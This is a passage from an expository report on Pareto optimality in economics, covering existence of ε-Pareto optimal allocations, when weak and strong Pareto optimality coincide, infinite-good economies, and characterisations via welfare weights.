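Suppose Alice and Bob receive amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$ of a good, each has utility equal to the amount received, and the rules require $x_1 + x_2 < 1$. The feasible set is bounded but not closed, because it excludes the allocations with $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. No allocation is even weakly PO, because the unused amount $s = 1 - x_1 - x_2$ is always positive, and giving each person another $s/3$ makes both better off.

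Both people can gain any amount below $s/2$ at once, so the common gain is $s/2$, although no alternative attains it. The allocation is therefore ε-PO exactly when $s/2 \le \varepsilon$, that is, when

$$x_1 + x_2 \ge 1 - 2\varepsilon.$$

For ε = 0.05, the two must together receive at least 0.9. Such allocations exist for every ε > 0, but no single allocation qualifies for every ε. As ε shrinks, the qualifying allocations get closer to the missing line.

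### Why epsilon-Pareto optimality is easy to get

ε-PO allocations exist under a much weaker assumption than compactness. It is enough that one person's utility has an upper bound.

Suppose person 1's utility is bounded above on the feasible set, and let $M$ be its supremum. By the definition of a supremum, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a feasible allocation $x$ with $u_1(x_1) \ge M - \varepsilon$. No other feasible allocation can raise person 1's utility by more than $\varepsilon$, so none can raise everyone's by more than $\varepsilon$, and $x$ is $\varepsilon$-Pareto optimal.

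This proof places no condition on what the other people receive. Suppose Alice wants only flour and Bob wants only fuel. If we give Alice all the flour and throw the fuel away, the allocation is weakly PO and ε-PO for every ε. Proving only that an ε-PO allocation exists therefore establishes very little. The result becomes interesting when the allocation must also be fair, since it may then be impossible to maximize one person's utility.

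Bounding a weighted sum of everyone's utilities gives a stronger result. Suppose that such a sum $W$, with strictly positive weights, is bounded above, and let $w$ be the smallest weight. Choose $x$ so that $W(x)$ is within $w\varepsilon$ of the supremum. If nobody loses in a move from $x$ to $y$, the weighted gains add up to at most $w\varepsilon$, so the gains themselves add up to at most $\varepsilon$. The total gain of $x$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, which rules out an allocation that pours away the fuel when $\varepsilon$ is small.

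Tanaka (1995), in *Approximately Efficient Solutions for Vector optimization Problems*, gives a closely related result for minimisation. In terms of utility, his definition of approximate efficiency allows a Pareto improvement only if the new profile lies within distance ε of the old one. If a weighted sum of utilities with strictly positive weights is bounded, such points exist for every ε > 0. The fair coin toss is half a unit from the PO profile, so it fails this definition for every ε below 0.5. A point that satisfies the definition for every ε > 0 is PO, not just weakly PO.

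### Keeping only the allocations that are at least as good

The standard proof needs only part of the feasible set to be compact. For any feasible allocation $z$, the feasible allocations that everyone finds at least as good as $z$ form an *upper section* of the feasible set. If this section is compact and the utilities are upper semicontinuous on it, a sum of utilities with positive weights has a maximiser $x$ there. This $x$ is PO among all feasible allocations, because any feasible allocation that improved on it would also be at least as good as $z$ for everyone, and so would be in the section. Nobody does worse at $x$ than at $z$. If $z$ is what people owned at the start, economists call $x$ *individually rational*.

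Taking an upper section helps when the missing points are bad ones, but not with $x_1 + x_2 < 1$, where every upper section also lacks its edge. *Pareto-Optima for a Generalized Ramsey Model* (Frerick, Müller-Fürstenberger and colleagues, 2019) covers a case where it helps. The Ramsey model, from a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, concerns how households divide their income between consumption and saving. In the generalized version, several households can borrow from each other over finitely many periods, as long as their total capital never becomes negative. Consumption must be positive in every period because utility functions like the logarithm are undefined at zero, so the feasible set is not closed. According to Frerick and colleagues, the literature often ignores this difficulty.

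The proof first uses wages, interest rates and starting capital to limit how much any household can accumulate. Because the group's capital can't be negative, no household can owe more than the others hold, which in turn limits consumption. The proof then fixes a feasible reference plan and keeps only the plans that are at least as good for every household. In these plans, consumption cannot come close to zero. Suppose a household lives for two periods, its utility is the sum of the logarithms of its consumption, and it can never consume more than 10 units in a period. The reference plan gives it one unit in each period and so a utility of 0. A plan that is at least as good must satisfy $\log c_0 \ge -\log c_1 \ge -\log 10$, so $c_0 \ge 0.1$. Because consumption has a positive lower bound, the set of remaining plans is compact, and a Pareto-optimal plan exists.

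The floor on consumption depends on utility falling without limit as consumption approaches zero, which the stated assumptions do not ensure. They require only that *marginal* utility become infinite there, and the square root also meets that condition. With square-root utility, the reference plan gives a utility of 2, while a household that consumes 10 units in one period gets more than 3, however little it consumes in the other. Its consumption in that other period can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero.

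The conclusion still holds for square-root utility, but the proof is different. If we allow zero consumption, the feasible set becomes compact, so some plan maximises the sum of utilities. Suppose this plan had zero consumption somewhere. Mixing in a small share λ of a plan with positive consumption everywhere would raise utility at that point by order $\sqrt{\lambda}$ and lower it elsewhere by at most order λ. For small λ the sum would rise, contradicting maximality. So the maximising plan has positive consumption everywhere and belongs to the original feasible set.

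Upper sections can also fail on a compact feasible set, if a utility function is not upper semicontinuous. Boyd (1989), in *The Existence of Equilibrium in Infinite-Dimensional Spaces*, gives an example with two people and two goods. Each person owns one unit of each good. Person 2's utility is the total amount $x+y$. Person 1's utility is $y$ if $x > 0$, and 0 if $x = 0$, so person 1 needs some of the first good but doesn't care how much. In any individually rational allocation person 1 must have some $x$, and can always hand half of it to person 2 at no cost. So no individually rational allocation is PO. (Boyd's text halves $y$ instead, apparently by a slip.)

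No weakly PO allocation exists here. Person 2 must also hold some $y$, and can give person 1 a little of it in exchange for the extra $x$, so that both gain. If $x_1$ is person 1's amount of the first good, the common gain is $x_1/2$. Individually rational ε-PO allocations still exist for every ε > 0. The same happens with the constraint $x_1 + x_2 < 1$, but here a downward jump in utility excludes the boundary.

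Boyd also proves existence without using utility functions. He assumes that the feasible set is compact and that, for each person and any given share, the set of shares they like at least as much is closed. Preferences may be incomplete, so a person may be unable to compare some shares. If allocations keep getting better for everyone, compactness ensures that some feasible allocation is at least as good as all of them. Zorn's lemma then gives a feasible allocation that is individually rational and PO.

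### Infinitely many goods

Economists usually treat bread today and bread tomorrow as different goods, so an economy with no final date has infinitely many goods. Closed and bounded sets then need not be compact. For example, suppose that plan $k$ provides one unit at date $k$ and nothing at any other date. No plan provides more than one unit at any date, but any two plans differ by a full unit at some date, so no subsequence converges if convergence means that the largest difference at any date shrinks to zero.

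Requiring convergence only at each date separately restores compactness when each date's stock is bounded. But it makes upper semicontinuity harder to satisfy, because more sequences count as convergent. For example, suppose a person cares only about the distant future, and plan $k$ provides nothing before date $k$ and one unit per date from then on. Each plan is worth 1 to this person, but as $k$ grows, the plans converge date by date to a plan that never provides anything, which is worth 0.

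Eveson and Thijssen (2013), in *Beyond the Horizon*, illustrate this trade-off between continuity and compactness with an example from the economist Aloisio Araujo. Two people each own one unit at every date. Person 1 discounts the future and has utility $\sum_t (1/2)^t x_t$. Person 2's utility is the limit inferior of consumption, roughly the level that consumption does not fall below in the long run. Each gets utility 1 from their own endowment and could get at most 2.

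Give person 1 both units up to date $T$ and person 2 both units afterwards. Person 2 then has utility 2, and person 1 has $2 - 2^{1-T}$: 1.5 for $T=2$, and about 1.998 for $T=10$. Every one of these allocations is weakly PO, because person 2 is satiated. None is PO, because person 1 could have one more date at no cost to person 2. The only PO allocation gives person 1 everything at every date, and that leaves person 2 with 0. So this economy has individually rational allocations that are weakly PO, but none that are PO. (Eveson and Thijssen use the term "weak optimum" for what this report calls PO.)

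*Lack of Pareto Optimal Allocations in Economies with Infinitely Many Commodities* (Araujo, 1985) shows in general that continuous preferences guarantee an individually rational PO allocation exactly when continuity, under the chosen notion of closeness, also forces consumers to be impatient. Boyd considers infinity itself less important. In his view, the existence problem arises whenever no single notion of closeness makes the feasible set compact and preferences upper semicontinuous, and his two-good example is a finite case.

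Eveson and Thijssen study when the utility possibility set contains its edge even though people value the indefinite future. In their model, each person puts weights on consumption at every date and on the level to which consumption converges. The set contains its edge exactly when, for each pair of people, the ratio of their weights on date $t$ approaches, as $t$ grows, the ratio of their weights on the limit. If Alice's weights on distant dates shrink much more slowly than Bob's, an efficient plan would have to give her nearly everything at distant dates but still divide the limit level between them. No plan can do both, because consumption at distant dates determines the limit. Adding people who judge a plan by its worst date doesn't change the condition.

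Many theorems for economies with infinitely many goods assume that the utility possibility set is closed. In *Cones with Semi-interior Points and Equilibrium*, Basile, Graziano and colleagues (2016) can drop this assumption for a special class of these economies, in which the bundles of at most a given size still form a compact set.

Weakly PO allocations can also fail to exist, as the title of Foivos Xanthos's 2014 paper, *Non-existence of weakly Pareto optimal allocations*, indicates. If more goods never make anyone worse off and one person may have everything, then giving that person everything is weakly PO, however many goods there are. Nonexistence must therefore come from limits on what people can hold, from preferences under which more goods can make someone worse off, or from a requirement such as individual rationality.

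### Dividing land

Land, or any other good that people can cut anywhere, also offers infinitely many choices, since a plot can have any shape. Suppose that each person values a plot at the sum of the values of its parts, and that a single point is worth nothing. A theorem that Lyapunov proved in 1940, and that Dubins and Spanier applied to cake division in 1961, then implies that the set of possible utility profiles is compact and convex. A sum of utilities with positive weights therefore has a maximum over this set, and any division that attains it is PO.

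With equal weights, giving each point to whoever values the land there most maximises the sum of values. Suppose Alice values a strip from 0 to 1 evenly, at 1 per unit of length, while Bob values the land at point $t$ at $2t$ per unit. Bob values the land more than Alice does to the right of the midpoint, so he gets the right half, worth 0.75 to him, and Alice gets the left half, worth 0.5 to her. The sum is 1.25, the highest of any division.

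If everyone must have a single connected piece, the argument is even simpler because the standard proof applies directly. A division of the strip then consists of the positions of the cuts and the order of the owners. The possible cut positions form a closed and bounded set, there are finitely many orders, and the value of each piece changes continuously as a cut moves.

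## From weak to strong Pareto optimality

Some existence proofs, such as the one that maximises the smallest utility, guarantee only weak Pareto optimality. This is enough in a textbook economy, where every weakly PO allocation is also PO. In other settings, if the feasible set is compact, one can replace a weakly PO allocation with a PO one that is at least as good for everybody, though the replacement may be less fair.

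### Sharing out the gain

**Suppose that goods are divisible, that nothing limits how much one person can hold, and that each person's utility depends only on their own share, varies continuously with it, and rises whenever they get more of any good. Then an allocation is weakly PO exactly when it is PO.**

PO implies weak PO, so only the converse needs a proof. Suppose that $x$ is not PO. Then some feasible $y$ makes one person, say Bob, better off than at $x$ and nobody worse off. Gottlieb (2022), in *General Equilibrium Theory*, proves the converse by taking a small part of Bob's share in $y$ and dividing it among everyone else.

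1. Bob holds a positive amount of some good at $y$. If he held nothing, he would have the lowest utility possible and could not be better off than at $x$.
2. Take a small amount $\delta$ of that good away from him. His utility is continuous, so if $\delta$ is small enough he still prefers his share to the one he had at $x$.
3. Give each of the other $n-1$ people an amount $\delta/(n-1)$. Each of them now has more than at $y$, and so is strictly better off than at $x$.

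Everybody has gained, so $x$ is not weakly PO.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob divide one sack of flour and one can of fuel. Alice values each at 1, Bob values the fuel at 2 and the flour at 1, and a fraction of a good is worth that fraction of its full value. If each has half of both goods, Alice's utility is 1 and Bob's is 1.5. If they trade so that Alice has all the flour and Bob all the fuel, Alice's utility is still 1 and Bob's rises to 2. If Bob then gives Alice a tenth of the fuel, her utility is 1.1 and his is 1.8, so both are better off than with half of each good. The same is true for any transfer of less than a quarter of the can.

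An exam answer from UC Davis applies the same step to groups to compare the *core* with the *weak core*. An allocation is in the core if no group, trading only what its members own, can make at least one member better off without making any worse off. It is in the weak core if no group can make all its members better off in this way. The two sets coincide when preferences are continuous and strictly increasing. The theorem above is the case in which the group contains everybody.

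To confirm that $x$ is PO, one normally has to check for each person that they can't gain without a loss to somebody else. Gottlieb points out that under the theorem's assumptions, checking one person is enough, because anybody else who could gain could pass part of the gain to that person.

### Where the argument breaks down

The flour and fuel example uses the same numbers as the two-room example, with amounts in place of chances. The only difference is that each person's chances must sum to 1, whereas the amounts have no cap. When Bob has room A for certain and gives Alice a tenth of his chance, she must therefore give up a tenth of her chance of room B. Her utility stays at 1, so Bob cannot make her better off.

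Echenique and colleagues attribute waste of this kind to people who are satiated, but a cap can cause it even when nobody is. Suppose three people need one room each. Dan and Eve value room A at 2 and rooms B and C at 1, while Finn values room B at 2 and the others at 1. Dan and Eve toss a coin for room A, the loser gets room B, and Finn gets room C. Dan and Eve have an expected value of 1.5 each and Finn has 1, so all three are below their maximum of 2. The allocation is still weakly PO, because Dan and Eve can't both have a better chance of room A. It is not PO, because Finn could have room B, and whoever loses the toss would be just as happy in room C. Finn would gain 1 from this change, but he has nothing to give Dan and Eve that would make them better off too.

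Weak and strong PO can also differ without a cap if an agent is satiated. If Alice can use only one litre of water and Bob always wants more, a division of three litres that gives Alice two is weakly PO, since she cannot be made better off, but not strongly PO, since giving one of her litres to Bob would help him without hurting her.

If the sack and the can are sealed, the goods can't be divided. Suppose Alice has the fuel and Bob has the flour, so that each has utility 1. Swapping would raise Bob to 2 and leave Alice at 1. Alice can get more than 1 only by having both goods, which leaves Bob with nothing. No deterministic allocation therefore makes both better off, so the present one is weakly PO. A lottery, however, can have the same effect as dividing the fuel. With probability 0.9, Alice gets the flour and Bob the fuel, and with probability 0.1 Alice gets both. Their expected utilities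 are 1.1 and 1.8, as they were when Bob gave up a tenth of the fuel. In the two-room example lotteries don't help, because the cap prevents Alice from ever having both rooms.

With indivisible goods, even an extremely wasteful allocation can be weakly PO. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) gives the example of discarding all the goods, which leaves nobody envious but wastes everything. If there are fewer goods than people, discarding them all is also weakly PO among definite allocations, because somebody gets nothing however the goods are divided.

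Continuity matters as well, and upper semicontinuity, which is enough for existence, is not enough here. Let Alice and Bob each value a sack of flour at 1 and a can of fuel at 1, and let Bob, a baker, get a bonus of 1 if he has the full sack. With half of each good, both have utility 1. If Bob gets all the flour and Alice all the fuel, Alice still has 1 and Bob has 2, but Bob can't give Alice any flour without losing the whole bonus. No division makes both strictly better off than the equal one, since without the bonus their utilities add up to at most 2, and with it Alice gets at most the fuel, which is worth 1 to her. So the equal division is weakly PO but not PO.

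### Local nonsatiation is not enough

Economists often replace "more of every good is better" with a weaker assumption, *local nonsatiation*, which says that for every share there is a better one arbitrarily close to it. Che and colleagues show with an example that, under this assumption, a weakly Pareto optimal allocation may still not be strongly Pareto optimal. There is one unit of each of two goods. Person 1's utility is the amount of good 1 they receive, and person 2's is the square root of their amount of good 1 plus their amount of good 2. Both are locally nonsatiated because a little more of good 1 would always make either of them better off.

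Now suppose person 1 gets all of good 1 and half of good 2, and person 2 gets the rest. Their utilities are 1 and 0.5. The allocation is weakly PO because person 1 already has all of good 1 and can't do better. But giving person 2 the other half of good 2 would raise person 2's utility to 1 without making person 1 worse off. Person 2 would then hold only good 2, which is of no use to person 1, so no slice of person 2's share could make person 1 better off. Local nonsatiation doesn't prevent this, because the better share it guarantees person 1 may require more of good 1 than exists.

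An exercise in Gottlieb's notes shows that weak PO does not imply PO even under the stronger assumption of *monotone* preferences. Preferences are monotone if more of every good at once makes a person better off. Suppose Ann values two goods equally, Bob cares only about the first, and Bob holds all of both. His preferences are monotone, and the allocation is weakly PO because he cannot be made better off. It is not PO, because giving Ann the second good would help her without hurting him. The allocation also maximises Bob's utility subject to Ann being no worse off, so checking this condition for Bob alone does not establish PO here.

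### Money

The slice argument can work with just one divisible good that everybody always wants more of, if people can hold any amount of it and their utilities vary continuously with it. The other goods can be indivisible or capped, and some people may not care about them. But somebody who gains from the change must have some of the divisible good left to give. The argument fails in the example from Che and colleagues because person 2, who would gain, holds none of good 1, even though both people always want more of it.

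Money is the usual candidate for this role. *Revealed Preferences of One-Sided Matching* (2022) studies people who trade indivisible objects and money. It explains that the weak core and the core nearly always coincide, because those who gain from a trade can make small payments to those who are indifferent. The exception is a trade in which everyone who gains has spent all their money.

Suppose Alice owns a bicycle that is worth 10 euros to her and 15 euros to Bob, who has only 10 euros. A sale at 10 euros leaves Alice as well off as before and makes Bob 5 euros better off, but Bob cannot pay more to make Alice better off too. Without lotteries, leaving the bicycle with Alice is therefore weakly PO but not PO. If Bob could borrow 2 euros, he could pay 12 and both would gain.

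*Fair Division with Money and Prices* (2022) avoids the problem by allowing payments of any size. A person's utility is the value of their objects plus any money they receive, minus any money they pay. An allocation is then PO exactly when it maximises the total value of the objects to their holders, whatever the payments.

Payments also connect the common gain and the total gain. If the total value could be higher by $T$, people can move to the best assignment and use payments to split the increase equally, so

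$$c(x) = \frac{T(x)}{n}.$$

If the values in the two-room example are sums of money, giving Bob room A for certain instead of tossing a fair coin raises the total from 2.5 to 3. If Bob then pays Alice 0.25, she has 1.25 and he has 1.75, so each has 0.25 more than under the coin toss. When such payments are allowed, the coin toss is no longer weakly PO, and it is ε-PO only if ε is at least 0.25.

Without payments of this kind, the two gains can differ greatly even where the equivalence theorem holds. Suppose that Alice's utilities in the flour and fuel example are divided by 1,000. When each person has half of each good, the total gain is still 0.5, because Bob can get all the fuel in exchange for his flour. But the common gain is only about 0.00025, because even a quarter of the can of fuel adds just 0.00025 to Alice's utility. The theorem guarantees only that the common gain is positive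 when the total gain is positive, so an allocation that is ε-PO for a small ε may still be far from PO.

### Improving an allocation until it is Pareto optimal

When weak PO and PO differ, one can move to a PO allocation instead of adding assumptions that make the two notions coincide. If the feasible set is compact and utilities are upper semicontinuous, then for every allocation $x$ that is not PO, some PO allocation makes somebody better off than at $x$ and nobody worse off.

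The proof uses the earlier argument for upper sections. Among the feasible allocations that leave everyone at least as well off as $x$, any $y$ that maximises the sum of utilities is PO. Since $x$ is not PO, the sum is larger at $y$, so somebody is better off at $y$ than at $x$. Without the two assumptions, there may be no such $y$, as in Araujo's economy with infinitely many dates.

Nobody is worse off at $y$ than at $x$, so $y$ satisfies every minimum-utility guarantee that $x$ satisfies. For example, if everyone at $x$ is at least as well off as they would be with their own endowment, or with an equal chance of every room, the same is true at $y$. If $x$ is in the weak core, so is $y$, because any group that could use its own goods to make all its members better off than at $y$ could also make them all better off than at $x$.

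Envy-freeness is different because it compares a person's share with other people's shares, which also change. Even if Carol's share stays the same, she may start to envy Bob when his improves.

Suppose three people each need a room, and there are one room A and two rooms B. Alice values every room at 1, while Bob and Carol each value room A at 2 and a room B at 1. If each person has a one-third chance of room A, Alice's utility is 1 and Bob's and Carol's are 4/3. Nobody envies anyone, since they all have the same chances. The allocation is weakly PO because no allocation gives Alice more than 1. It is not PO because Bob and Carol would be better off, and Alice no worse off, if she traded them her chance of room A for a chance of a room B.

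| Who gets Alice's third of a chance | Alice | Bob | Carol | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps it | 1 | 4/3 | 4/3 | none |
| Bob | 1 | 5/3 | 4/3 | Carol envies Bob |
| Carol | 1 | 4/3 | 5/3 | Bob envies Carol |
| Bob and Carol, half each | 1 | 3/2 | 3/2 | none |

Every way of dividing Alice's third between Bob and Carol raises the sum of utilities by 1/3, so maximising the total gain does not favour the even split. Standard software may well miss the even split, because the simplex method, a common way to solve linear programs, searches the corners of the feasible region. Here the corners with the largest sum are the two that give the whole third to one person.

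Breaking ties in favour of the person with the lowest utility selects the even split, but only because Bob's and Carol's utilities are in the same units. Doubling Carol's values, to 4 for room A and 2 for room B, doesn't change her preferences over lotteries. But maximising the total gain now gives the whole third to Carol, whose gains count double, and Bob envies her. Maximising the smallest utility, then the next smallest and so on, gives it all to Bob, whose utility is below Carol's, and Carol envies him. The even split still leaves nobody envious, so avoiding envy has to be a separate requirement in the search.

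Sometimes no improvement meets that requirement. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each have one of three identical mugs. Alice has no use for mugs, while Bob and Carol always want more. Nobody envies anybody, and the allocation is weakly PO because Alice can't gain. In any PO allocation, Bob and Carol hold all three mugs, so one of them has at least two and the other envies them. A proof that an envy-free and weakly PO allocation exists therefore can't be turned into a proof for PO just by improving the allocation. If Bob and Carol can toss a coin for the third mug, each expects one and a half mugs and neither envies the other before the toss.

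## Welfare weights and limits of optimal allocations

Improving a weakly PO allocation until it is PO can make it unfair. Many proofs therefore search for a fair allocation among those that maximise some weighted sum of utilities, often by taking a limit. The kind of efficiency they obtain depends on whether some weights may be zero and whether efficiency is preserved in the limit.

Let $w$ be a list of welfare weights, and write $w \cdot v = \sum_i w_i v_i$ for the weighted sum of a utility profile $v$. Suppose that the utility possibility set $U$ is compact and *convex*, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Both conditions hold when $U$ comes from lotteries over finitely many allocations. If the feasible set is convex and the utilities are only concave, $U$ may not be convex. It becomes convex once we add every profile people could reach by throwing utility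 away, and this doesn't change which of the original profiles are PO or weakly PO.

### What positive weights miss

If all the weights are positive, every maximiser of the weighted sum is PO, as proved earlier. The converse is false. Suppose again that the profiles of Alice and Bob fill a quarter of a disc of radius 1. For weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, the maximiser is the point on the arc in the direction of $(w_A, w_B)$. The profile (1, 0) is PO, because no other profile gives Alice as much as 1, but it is a maximiser only if Bob's weight is zero.

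The reason is the rate of exchange near (1, 0). Bob can gain 0.1 at a cost to Alice of about 0.005, or 0.01 at a cost of about 0.00005. However small Bob's weight is, some move along the arc gives him enough per unit of Alice's loss to raise the weighted sum. So (1, 0) is PO without being properly efficient. (Without convexity, positive weights can also miss PO profiles at which every rate of exchange is moderate.)

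### What non-negative weights deliver

**If $U$ is convex, a profile in $U$ is weakly PO exactly when it maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights, not all zero.**

One direction is already familiar: a change that made everyone better off would raise the weighted sum, so a maximiser is weakly PO.

For the other direction, let $v$ be weakly PO. We separate the feasible utility vectors from those that give everyone more than $v$ does with a hyperplane, and use the coefficients of its normal vector as the weights.

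1. Let $G$ be the set of all profiles, feasible or not, that give everyone more than $v$ does. This set is convex, because the average of two such profiles also gives everyone more than $v$. It has no point in common with $U$, because $v$ is weakly PO.
2. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary (a line for two people, a plane for three) divides any two nonempty convex sets that have no common point. So there are numbers $w_1, \dots, w_n$, not all zero, and a number $c$ such that $w \cdot u \le c \le w \cdot z$ for every $u$ in $U$ and every $z$ in $G$.
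3. None of these numbers is negative. If $w_i$ were negative, we could raise person $i$'s utility in $z$ without limit. The profile would stay in $G$, but $w \cdot z$ would fall below $c$.
4. Adding a small $\delta > 0$ to everyone's utility in $v$ gives a profile in $G$, so $w \cdot v + \delta \sum_i w_i \ge c$. Letting $\delta$ shrink to zero gives $w \cdot v \ge c$. Since $v$ is in $U$, also $w \cdot v \le c$. So $w \cdot v = c$, and $v$ maximises the weighted sum over $U$.

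In the two-room example, the boundary is the vertical line on which Alice's utility is 1, so all the weight is on Alice.

*Proof of fungibility theorem* (Nisan, 2013), a short proof on the forum LessWrong, shows that every PO profile maximises a sum with non-negative weights. Nisan separates $U$ from the profiles that are at least as good as $v$ for everyone. That set touches $U$ at $v$, so he first separates smaller pieces and then takes a limit of the boundaries. Using only profiles that are strictly better for everyone avoids this step and also covers the weakly PO profiles. Che and colleagues credit the exact match between weak PO and non-negative weights to a 1981 paper by Menahem Yaari, who weakened PO to obtain it.

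### The chain of inclusions

Che and colleagues arrange the possible notions in a chain, in which each set contains the one before:

$$\text{positive-weight maximisers} \;\subseteq\; \text{PO} \;\subseteq\; \text{limits of positive-weight maximisers} \;\subseteq\; \text{non-negative-weight maximisers}.$$

In 1953, Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell published the theorem that every PO profile is in the set of limits. In the quarter disc, for example, weights of 10 for Alice and 1 for Bob give a profile of about (0.995, 0.0995), and as Alice's weight grows, the profile approaches (1, 0).

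A game gives a short proof. Let $v$ be PO and let $\delta$ be a small positive number. A planner chooses a profile $u$ in $U$ to maximise $w \cdot (u - v)$, and a critic chooses weights $w$ to minimise it. The weights must add up to 1 and each be at least $\delta$. By the minimax theorem, this game has an equilibrium $(u^\delta, w^\delta)$. The profile $u^\delta$ maximises the weighted sum for $w^\delta$, so it is a positive-weight maximiser. The planner could get 0 by choosing $v$, so the equilibrium value is at least 0. Since $w^\delta$ minimises the payoff against $u^\delta$, we have $w \cdot (u^\delta - v) \ge 0$ for all allowed weights $w$.

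As $\delta$ goes to zero, some subsequence of the profiles $u^\delta$ converges, by compactness, to a profile $u$ in $U$, and $w \cdot (u - v) \ge 0$ for all positive weights $w$. Putting almost all the weight on any person $i$ shows that $u_i \ge v_i$. Since $v$ is PO, $u = v$.

We prove the last inclusion by taking limits of the weights. If we scale each list of weights to add up to 1, some subsequence converges, and the limiting profile maximises the weighted sum for the limiting weights. But some of those weights may be zero, so this argument only shows that the limit is weakly PO.

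A three-person example, adapted from Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell, shows that a limit of PO points need not be PO. Let $U$ be the convex hull of the quarter circle $(\sin t, \cos t, 0)$, for $t$ from 0 to $\pi/2$, and the apex $(0, 1, 1)$. This set is a cone whose base is a segment of a disc.

For $t$ strictly between 0 and $\pi/2$, the weights $(\sin t, \cos t, 1 - \cos t)$ are all positive. With these weights, the point of the arc at $t$ has a weighted sum of $\sin^2 t + \cos^2 t = 1$, the apex has $\cos t + 1 - \cos t = 1$, and the point at any other angle $s$ has $\cos(s - t) < 1$. The maximisers are therefore all the points on the line segment from the point at $t$ to the apex, and all of them are PO.

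At the two ends of the arc, some weights vanish:

- At $t = \pi/2$ the weights become (1, 0, 1), and the maximisers form the line from (1, 0, 0) to the apex. All of them are PO, because along this line person 1 loses whenever the others gain. But apart from the apex, none of them maximises a sum with positive weights, since any positive weight on person 2 favours moving along the arc.
- At $t = 0$ only person 2 has a positive weight, and the maximisers form the line from (0, 1, 0) to the apex. The apex improves on every other profile on this line, because person 3 gains and nobody loses. These profiles are limits of PO profiles but are not PO themselves.

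| Set | Two-room example | Quarter disc | Three-person cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-weight maximisers | (1, 2) | the arc without its ends | lines to the apex for $0 < t < \pi/2$ |
| PO | (1, 2) | the whole arc | also the line for $t = \pi/2$ |
| Limits of positive-weight maximisers | (1, 2) | the whole arc | also the line for $t = 0$ |
| Non-negative-weight maximisers (weakly PO) | the whole segment from (1, 1) to (1, 2) | the whole arc | no further profiles |

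### Repeated maximisation

A weight of zero ignores a person completely, but even a tiny positive weight may count them too much. Repeated maximisation avoids this problem by counting some people only to break ties. By the theorem mentioned earlier, the profiles that survive every round are exactly the PO profiles if no weight is negative and all weights in the last round are positive.

Every survivor is PO. Suppose that $u$ survives all rounds and that some $z$ in $U$ makes somebody better off and nobody worse off than under $u$. In every round the weighted sum of $z$ is at least that of $u$, so $z$ survives too. In the last round all weights are positive, so $z$ has a strictly larger sum than $u$, which contradicts the survival of $u$.

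The converse is harder to prove. Che and colleagues first allow people to throw utility away, then start from a Pareto optimal profile $v$ and construct the rounds.

1. They take the smallest *face* that contains $v$. A face is a flat part of the set, such as a corner, an edge or a side. Every profile in the smallest face is PO. If one of them were not, mixing its improvement with a profile on the far side of $v$ would improve on $v$.
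2. A theorem of convex geometry guarantees that a finite sequence of maximisations narrows the set down to this face. Each one lowers the dimension, so at most $n$ rounds are necessary. The weights in this sequence may be negative, though.
3. If no earlier round has counted a person, that person can throw utility away without dropping out of the current set of survivors. Their next weight can't be negative, because the sum would then grow without limit.
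4. If an earlier round has counted a person, their weight may be negative. Adding a large multiple of the previous round's weights makes it positive. This doesn't change the outcome, because all the survivors have the same sum under the previous weights.
5. By the last round everyone has a positive weight. Otherwise some person could throw utility away within the final face, and the face would contain a profile that is not PO.

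In the cone, the profile (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is halfway between (1, 0, 0) and the apex. The weights (1, 0, 1) select the line segment between these two points. The weights (2, 1, 1) then give every profile on the segment a sum of 2, so the halfway point is still selected. The second round has to count persons 1 and 3 again, because it would select the apex if it counted only person 2. Che and colleagues use a similar example to show that one cannot always divide people into separate groups that take turns, as in a serial dictatorship.

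The profile (0, 1, 0) survives the first round only if all the weight is on person 2. The remaining candidates are then the profiles on the line to the apex, which differ only in what person 3 receives. Giving person 3 any positive weight eliminates (0, 1, 0).

*“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a later version, adds a characterisation with a single round. It uses hyperreal weights, which can be infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than every positive real number. People who count only in later rounds of repeated maximisation receive infinitesimal weights. At (1, 0) in the quarter disc, Alice's weight is 1 and Bob's is infinitesimal, so no real gain for Bob along the arc can compensate for Alice's loss. The ranking of profiles behind both methods satisfies the usual axioms for weighted sums, except that continuity has to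 be weaker, because a continuous ranking would prevent one person's weight from being infinitely smaller than another's.

One can also replace the weighted sums by products. In the *Supplement to “‘Near’ Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima”* (2024), Che and colleagues consider a sequence of negotiations in which the group grows until it includes everyone. Each group maximises the product of its members' utilities, each raised to a power that represents that member's bargaining strength. When utilities are positive, the outcomes of such sequences are again exactly the PO profiles.

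### When the sets coincide

Non-negative weights guarantee PO whenever weak PO and PO coincide, as in an economy where everyone always wants more of every divisible good. They also guarantee it if $U$ is *strictly* convex, meaning that the points between any two of its profiles lie in its interior. If $z$ makes somebody better off than at $u$ and nobody worse off, the point halfway between them is in the interior, so some nearby profile in $U$ makes everyone better off than at $u$.

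Positive weights reach every PO profile if people judge lotteries over finitely many allocations by expected utility. The linear program for the total gain provides a proof. Let $u_i(k)$ be person $i$'s utility in definite allocation $k$. By linear programming duality, the total gain at a profile $v$ equals

$$\min_{w} \Big\{ \max_k \sum_i w_i u_i(k) - \sum_i w_i v_i \;:\; w_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i \Big\}.$$

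If $v$ is PO, its total gain is 0, so some weights of at least 1 make the difference 0. With these weights, no definite allocation or lottery has a larger weighted sum than $v$, so $v$ maximises a sum with positive weights. For the fair coin toss in the two-room example, the difference is $0.5\,w_B$, and its minimum over weights of at least 1 is 0.5, the total gain found earlier.

The proof depends on the minimum being attained. At (1, 0) in the quarter disc, the corresponding difference for $w_B = 1$ is $\sqrt{w_A^2 + 1} - w_A$. It is about 0.05 for $w_A = 10$ and approaches 0 as $w_A$ grows but never reaches it.

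Che and colleagues extend the result to concave, piecewise-linear utilities on a polyhedral feasible set. They also give an exact condition for any closed convex $U$. Add to $U$ every profile reachable by throwing utility away. Each PO profile must then lie in a face of this larger set that contains only PO profiles and is the set of maximisers of a single weighted sum of utilities.

Positive weights may reach every PO profile, and the set of PO profiles may be closed, but neither property implies the other. In the quarter disc, the PO profiles form a closed arc, but positive weights miss its ends. Che and colleagues draw the cone with an arc that stops before it reaches person 1's axis. Positive weights then reach all the PO profiles, including those at that end of the arc, but (0, 1, 0) is a limit of PO profiles without being PO.

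### The limit lemma

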